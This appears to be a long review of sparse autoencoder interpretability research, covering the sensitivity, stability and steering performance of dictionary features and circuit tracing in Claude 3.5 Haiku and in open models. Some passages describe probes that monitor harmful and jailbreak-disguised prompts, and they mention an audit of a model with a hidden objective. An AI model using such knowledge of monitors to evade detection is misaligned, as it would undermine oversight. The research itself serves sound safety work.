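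A high score means that an explanation fits the texts that activate a feature. It reveals little about the feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it activates on similar texts, which Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each feature and asked it for ten new ones of the same kind. They measured sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature, so a watermelon feature that activated on four of ten new sentences about watermelons would score 0.4.

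Of the 1,347 readable features, all but 82 responded to more than half of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, compared a sample of the texts a feature had missed with that feature's real examples. They rated 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 percent of texts that had activated the feature. The low scores therefore seem to reflect gaps in the features rather than poor imitations.

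Only 6 percent of the readable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, which is a modest problem for a dictionary of this size. The trend with size is more worrying. Average sensitivity fell as width increased across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries with between 65,000 and 1 million features, and Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven other designs. Absorption may be part of the reason. Because training penalises each active feature, a general "math" feature can end up inactive on algebra texts that a more specific algebra feature already covers. Anthropic's largest dictionary is more than 30 times wider than any of these, so its features may miss more, but outsiders can't measure that.

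### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

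Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods produce similar artifacts. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict this too, even though the network had learned nothing. They propose a null control, in which researchers run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and credit the trained model only with what goes beyond that result.

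Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained model's representations of individual tokens left in place
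- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature, then had to distinguish texts that correctly marked where the feature was active from texts that marked the wrong places.

In the 6.9B model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noisy inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. This is consistent with an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer models. A researcher who validated the method on a small model could therefore have trusted it too much on a large one.

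A random network can have readable features because a word enters it as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers transform that list in a consistent way. A feature in such a network can pick out the word "lion", and "responds to the word lion" is then a correct explanation. Fresh noise at every token destroys this consistency, and the scores collapse. Heap and colleagues similarly propose that random networks preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of language, but they leave the cause open.

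Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and randomised models, in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models, where features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

These results weaken Anthropic's comparison of random features with random neurons, because the team didn't score features from an untrained copy of Claude. They matter less for the case studies. A detector for a single token could not respond to a missing variable, a division by zero and an invalid input in several programming languages. No change to an untrained network would make it print a suitable error message. Méloux and colleagues call the null control a very low bar, because a method can pass it and still produce a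 wrong explanation. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network, as with the 85 perfect circuits found for one tiny XOR network.

### The same data with a different random seed

If SAEs discover features that the model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Each had about 32,000 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random seed.

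Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match those in one dictionary with those in the other. They used an algorithm that gives each feature a unique partner and makes the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the directions that features read and once on the directions that features write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

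Only 42 percent of the features were shared between dictionaries. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Training more dictionaries matched more features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of one dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the dictionary trained with the other seed had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to word fragments. A researcher with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

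Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Anthropic used, than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work had found more than 90 percent agreement for smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2. Anthropic's type of SAE is therefore the more stable one, but its dictionaries are far larger than any in the test, so nobody can estimate from the Pythia and Llama results how many of the 34 million features a second run would find. Gemma Scope can't answer this either, because all its SAEs used the same seed, as its creators told Paulo and Belrose.

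Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. The researchers also used a synthetic model to show how a real structure can recur without any single feature recurring. If a concept occupies several dimensions, two runs can describe the same space with sets of directions that are rotated relative to each other, so the individual directions don't match.

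*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistency between runs, reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations with the right design. The score is an average similarity between matched features, so it isn't comparable with the 30 percent of features that passed a threshold on Llama. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

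### No single correct list

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might divide a model's activations arbitrarily. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries approach a canonical set, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Their first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary had missed something. They concluded from this test that SAEs are incomplete. Their second method trains a new SAE, a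 meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE often split these directions into combinations that matched features from a smaller dictionary. As an invented example, a San Francisco direction might be roughly the sum of directions for cities, California and the sea. Larger dictionaries therefore add information, but the features they add aren't basic units.

The features a dictionary finds can depend heavily on its settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. With a language model, researchers don't know the right number in advance.

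Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a problem with how researchers average the quality of a dictionary. Most evaluations count every feature equally, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

ρ_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

Suppose five features are active with values 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and only the first has no clear meaning. Counted equally, 80 percent are readable. Weighted by dominance, here each feature's share of the total activation, the figure is 40 percent. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more redundant, with several features pointing in almost the same direction. A dictionary can therefore look monosemantic on average while its most dominant features mix meanings.

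How much this matters depends on how dominant those features are. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, but in some dictionaries they accounted for more than 30 percent. Activation is an imperfect guide to how much a feature affects the output. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Templeton and colleagues found that only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a reason not to assume that Zhang and Wang's dominant features drive the output.

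### Useful without being unique

Defenders of SAEs, including some of the people who found these problems, reply that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, just as a city can have both postal districts and school districts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its role is wrong. They cite a case where researchers changed a model's answer by sending a signal along a route that the model doesn't normally use.

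This reply works for findings about features that someone has found and tested. If suppressing the code-error feature makes Claude ignore a bug, that remains true even if another seed would have produced different features. But the reply doesn't help with claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose quote an early hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Templeton and colleagues gave a narrower example of a future claim, in which suppressing certain features would provide high assurance against helpful advice on chemical or biological weapons. That assurance would require a dictionary containing every relevant feature, and each feature would have to activate on all the text relevant to it. The tests on open models found failures of both kinds.

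### Verdicts

The results on sensitivity and untrained networks are relevant to Anthropic's published claim. The seed and canonical-unit results don't count against it, because Templeton and colleagues never said their list of features was unique or complete.

Anthropic claims that one feature responds to the same concept in many languages. The closest outside work that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe concerns features tied to a particular language, including an attempt to steer the output language of Llama 3.1 8B. They note that selectivity for a language doesn't establish that a feature responds to a concept across languages. A test of Anthropic's claim would need translated texts, along with versions of the same text in another script to rule out features that respond to the writing system.

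| Part of the claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs yield readable features in large models (the headline) | Qualified | Most of the features that Tian and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B were readable, but wider dictionaries had less sensitive features, and randomised 6.9B models scored about as well as trained ones |
| Features are abstract | Qualified | Features cover more tokens at later layers in trained models only, but this measures abstraction indirectly |
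| Features are multilingual | Not settled by these tests | Evidence about features for languages doesn't show that concept features work across them |
| There are features for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content | Not settled by these tests | The studies assessed whole dictionaries and didn't examine such features individually |
| The dictionaries are incomplete (Anthropic's own caveat) | Confirmed | Stitching and the comparison of seeds both revealed missing features |

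The verdict on the claim as a whole follows its headline and is "qualified".

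## Whether dictionary features are good for steering and detection

In May 2024, days after Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic let the public chat for 24 hours with a version of the model whose Golden Gate Bridge feature it had turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

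Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a role nor fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples). It called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and said the same techniques could change the strength of features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. It didn't compare the feature with other ways of getting the same behaviour. The demonstration is good news for safety only if features work well both for controlling what a model does and for detecting what it is doing. Researchers have since tested this on open models against methods that need less compute.

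### Steering Gemma 2 toward 500 concepts

The largest steering comparison is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, mainly at Stanford. They used the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Gemma Scope's dictionaries for two layers of each. They sampled 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's feature labels, so the dictionary supposedly had a feature for every concept. To train the competing methods, they assembled 144 short texts for each concept, half of which expressed it.

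To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and pushed its activations toward the concept while it answered. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

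The detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Share of concepts on which it steered better than the SAE feature | Detection (AUROC) |
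|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | 82.5% | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | – | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the 144 texts | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

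The difference in means is a simple steering method. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat the SAE feature on both tasks. Prompting, in which another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, beat both methods by a wide margin that grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both.

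Not every baseline won, though. The direction from a linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst for steering.

Wu and colleagues warned that Neuronpedia's automatic labels lean toward single words and miss more abstract concepts, so the poor SAE results partly reflect bad labels. In the table, when they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated their 144 texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Bad labels can therefore explain much of the detection gap, but picking features that detect concepts well didn't improve steering at all.

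### Probes built on features

AxBench used a single feature for detection. A fairer test lets a classifier combine several features, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations.

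With 113 tasks and many dictionaries, some SAE probe will score best by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees the test score. They compared this practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow.

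On Gemma 2 9B, with plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions where readable features might help, cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, and flipping up to half of the labels. Features gave no meaningful improvement in any of them.

They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another. One Gemma feature, which a language model had described as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so a monitor built on it would miss mentions of living rooms in French. Anthropic's Golden Gate feature responded to the bridge in several languages, but this one covered little more than an English expression.

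These results conflict with an October 2024 report from Anthropic that probes on features slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues gave two possible reasons. Anthropic had used a single dataset, which outsiders don't have, and it might be one of the few where feature probes do better. The baseline may also have been too weak. For both kinds of probe, Anthropic had taken the highest value of each input anywhere in the prompt. This makes sense for a feature if it stands for one thing, but it makes little sense for a raw activation number, which has no meaning on its own.

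Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second explanation on 60 of their datasets. When SAE probes could use the whole prompt and ordinary probes only its last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to attend to, the rate fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the paper, the team called its results "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier.

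### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published results on detecting harmful user requests to the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

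An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature couldn't even fit the training data. Combinations of features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on the new ones, although the team had expected the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. A developer who checked only familiar prompts would have thought the dictionary lost almost nothing. The team couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or whether Gemma has no such single concept and the probe was picking up a mixture of many.

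Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They based this on several attempts at useful tasks, including work by Wu and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, and on known flaws such as features that miss relevant text. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't call them useless. In a later post, the Google DeepMind team described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which measures progress on concrete tasks. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and its first two named authors, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, had also worked on the negative results.

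The team had put much of its effort into SAEs, which makes the negative result more credible. But the studies aren't fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the harmful-intent study and the 113-task study, and all three studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

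### Features for discovery

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in an exchange about the DeepMind post that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes than the raw activations. He thought the experiments tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts, which is a question about classifiers, not SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because a dictionary that splits activations into clean concepts should at least have come close to matching the raw activations.

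Smith and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. So the experiments are stronger evidence that features don't help with this task than that they fail to capture the model's concepts.

A related defence of dictionaries is that they help researchers find concepts nobody has thought to look for. The DeepMind team saw this benefit while building its own test. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realize that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed this otherwise.

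Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a single punctuation feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. But they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. Dictionaries are thus useful for discovery, but their advantage over simpler methods is smaller than it first appears. Marks himself noted that plain semantic search had done well in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective.

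Marks was most hopeful about cases where the problem is known but no data isolates it. In earlier work, he and others had used features to remove gender information from a classifier trained on people's biographies, without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked. Another participant in the exchange doubted that such cases would be common, since a developer could put the same effort into collecting the missing data. Whether features have a lasting advantage depends largely on who is right about this. There is less disagreement about known targets. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe and using an SAE when a reusable list of features helps with discovery.

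### Choosing better features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the steering result itself, claiming in the subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on many posts with that tag and few others. They dropped features that seemed unable to affect the model's output, kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each.

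On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way scored much higher than in AxBench and roughly matched LoRA at several sites. They still scored below prompting, so the title overstates the results. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on the original 500 concepts. Their own concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than in AxBench. On Llama 3.1 8B, they couldn't steer well with any of the Llama Scope features they chose.

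They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The choice of features and concepts probably matters more. The main lesson is that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but automatic labels are a poor way to find them.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why the search is hard. Researchers usually look for features that are active when a behaviour occurs, then steer the model by changing their values. Suppose a model has one feature for Turkey and one for the Turkish language, and they are always equally active. The model's score for the answer "Turkish" rises by 2 for each unit of the language feature and doesn't depend on the country feature. A probe trained on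 the country feature alone will predict that the score rises by 2 per unit, but removing that feature won't change the score.

Guo and colleagues instead estimate the effect of the intervention directly:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here H is the model's activations on a prompt, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which measures how much the output F changes for a small change in each activation. E is the average over prompts. In the example, the gradient along the country feature is zero, so α is also zero. The calculation needs one backward pass per prompt, the same operation that training uses.

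One study compared how well a gradient and a probe predict the direction of the effect of ablating a single feature. It used four public pairs of model and dictionary, drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. In one example, picked after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most associated with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

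This fits the AxBench result that a better detector didn't steer better. It seems to conflict with Jørgensen and Hansen, who also matched features to concepts by their activity and found that most of the improvement remained without the output filter. But they wanted features that would make a model write about a broad topic such as baseball, whereas Guo and colleagues predicted shifts in the probability of one specific answer. Activity may be enough to find a usable topic feature but not the most effective one. Guo and colleagues didn't compare feature steering with prompting, so their method may improve the choice of feature without closing the gap that AxBench measured.

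### Why a striking demonstration can score badly

Jørgensen and Hansen printed an answer that resembles Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude. They amplified a China feature in Gemma and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so its AxBench score was 0. It would have succeeded as a demonstration like Anthropic's, which was meant to show that a feature influences what the model writes about. Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, wanted control that leaves the model useful, and they found that stronger steering always made it follow instructions less well.

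The choice of examples also affects the results. Anthropic could pick one memorable feature out of millions, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled 500 without checking whether each one worked. The comparison with prompting measures only control over the model's output. Developers train chat models to follow prompts, so a prompt will usually be the better way to get a model to talk about a bridge, but it doesn't reveal which activations represent the bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", useful to researchers who want to check what a feature means and much less useful in a product.

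These results therefore only partly support Anthropic's explicit claim that amplifying a feature makes the model write about its concept. Well-chosen Gemma features did this, and the judge's concept rating is a reasonable control, since steering in a random direction would rarely produce text about baseball. But features chosen by their automatic labels steered poorly, and the method that worked on Gemma failed on Llama. Results on open models contradict the stronger claim that features work better than prompts or ordinary probes. Claude 3 Sonnet is larger than any of these models and has a different dictionary, so its results could differ.

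### Which results anyone can re-run

While Golden Gate Claude was online, people could only type questions to it, as Willison did. The open-model tests are much easier to repeat, though some are easier than others.

| Test | Publicly available | Obstacle to an exact re-run |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Models, SAEs, code and concept datasets | The judge is an OpenAI model that outsiders can query but not download |
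| 113 probing tasks | Models, SAEs and code | None for the main scores, which need no judge |
| Harmful intent | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope and most of the prompt datasets | The new prompts include an internal chat dataset |
| Steering with Stack Exchange labels | Model, SAEs, code, source posts and generated answers | The same kind of judge as AxBench |
| Gradient estimates of feature effects | Four pairs of model and dictionary | None apparent, as the method needs only gradients and interventions |

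Jørgensen and Hansen have already checked part of AxBench in this way. They steered Gemma 2 9B with 100 randomly chosen features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels and different layers from those Wu and colleagues used, and got largely consistent scores. They also found answers that the judge had plainly misread. For example, when a cavalry feature made the model write about a horse, the judge rated the concept as absent.

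## Circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku and redrawn on open models

A Texas feature on its own doesn't explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing the steps behind one answer as an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. By August researchers from five organisations had run it on open models.

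### From a prompt to a graph

The work starts with training a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs with sparse features. For each layer ℓ it computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, a_ℓ holds the values of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. The second line also includes features from earlier layers, since they can write to later layers. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22 percent.

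Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so its answer often differs from the original's. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token on half of the test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement model's estimate. They also freeze attention, so that each head draws on earlier tokens in the same proportions as in the original run, and they freeze a rescaling step called normalization. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

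With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a product:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The activation of the source feature is a_s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths from source to target. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 toward a Texas feature, it contributes 3 to the Texas feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions.

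Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps the ones that most influence the answer, and typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they grouped three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter, D, mattered. Sorting takes time and judgement, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

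The graph describes only the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, researchers change one group of features there, usually to a negative multiple of their values, and see whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse in later ones.

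### Error nodes and missing attention

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They feed into features and the answer, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware, which Haiku refused. Almost every node on the words of the request was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

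The replacement score measures the share of the influence on an answer that traces back to the prompt through features alone. Suppose "Austin" gets 60 percent of its input from a Texas feature and 40 percent from an error node, and the Texas feature gets 75 percent of its input from the token "Dallas" and the rest from another error node. The score is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and error nodes account for the other 0.55. A large error at one step reduces what every path through that step adds to the score. For one prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, and one built with single-layer transcoders scored 0.37.

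Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended to the first. Haiku picked (B), 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(B)" but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

### What Anthropic claimed about Haiku

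Lindsey and colleagues reported that Haiku works through intermediate steps before it answers, and that it represents the opposite of "small" with largely the same features in English, French and Chinese. In a medical example, the prompt listed only symptoms, but features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were active. Suppressing them changed which symptom the model asked about next. They also reported that Haiku picks rhyme words in advance, a claim that later work on open models has disputed.

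*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" tried. The published cases are successes, which the paper describes as existence proofs and a biased sample. They support the claim that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but they can't establish the paper's further claim that Haiku "routinely" uses several internal steps, because they don't show how often this happens.

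### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, Dallas features led to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A second path ran straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

Interventions on Haiku's features gave results that fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that aren't US states sometimes required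 a stronger intervention.

Gemma 2 2B gave a similar graph. Hanna and colleagues used Gemma Scope's single-layer transcoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer, far fewer than Anthropic had for Haiku. Their California swap also produced "Sacramento". In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) separately suppressed two of the steps through Neuronpedia's interface. Without the capital step, the model answered "Texas". Without the Texas step, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York, so it still named a state capital but for the wrong state. A random perturbation would be unlikely to produce either error.

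Gemma's graph also had the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Pushing the Texas features below zero may also suppress "Austin" directly, so the change of answer doesn't show that the direct path was too weak to produce "Austin" by itself. The results confirm that a model can take the intermediate step on this prompt, but they don't show how often Gemma or Haiku depends on such steps.

### The joint replication

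*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) pooled results from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the company Goodfire, the research group EleutherAI and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. They had three implementations of the method. Circuit-tracer by then supported Qwen3 4B as well as the two small models it had at launch, EleutherAI had written its own library, and Goodfire had built a third version and used it on GPT-2. A bug in one program is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern.

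According to the joint replication, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing and others were impossible to interpret. The behaviours and mechanisms were often "less 'exciting'" than Haiku's because the models were small. The Dallas graph was the clearest match. The researchers also published a Gemma graph for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". A single graph can't show how widely Gemma shares features across languages.

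Some results were new. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends, and it uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence. For rhymes with "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with a dedicated "-ent" feature. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models combine rough cues like this or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several.

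Goodfire's study of GPT-2 is the most useful check on the method, because Hanna and other researchers had already analysed the same behaviour with other methods in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's graph contained a feature that was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, a crude rule but better than chance. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

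The graph recovered relevant parts of the computation but looked different from the 2023 account, mainly because many of its features responded to very few inputs. The joint replication attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards sparse features. A researcher without the earlier study might have mistaken the narrow features for the way GPT-2 itself compares numbers.

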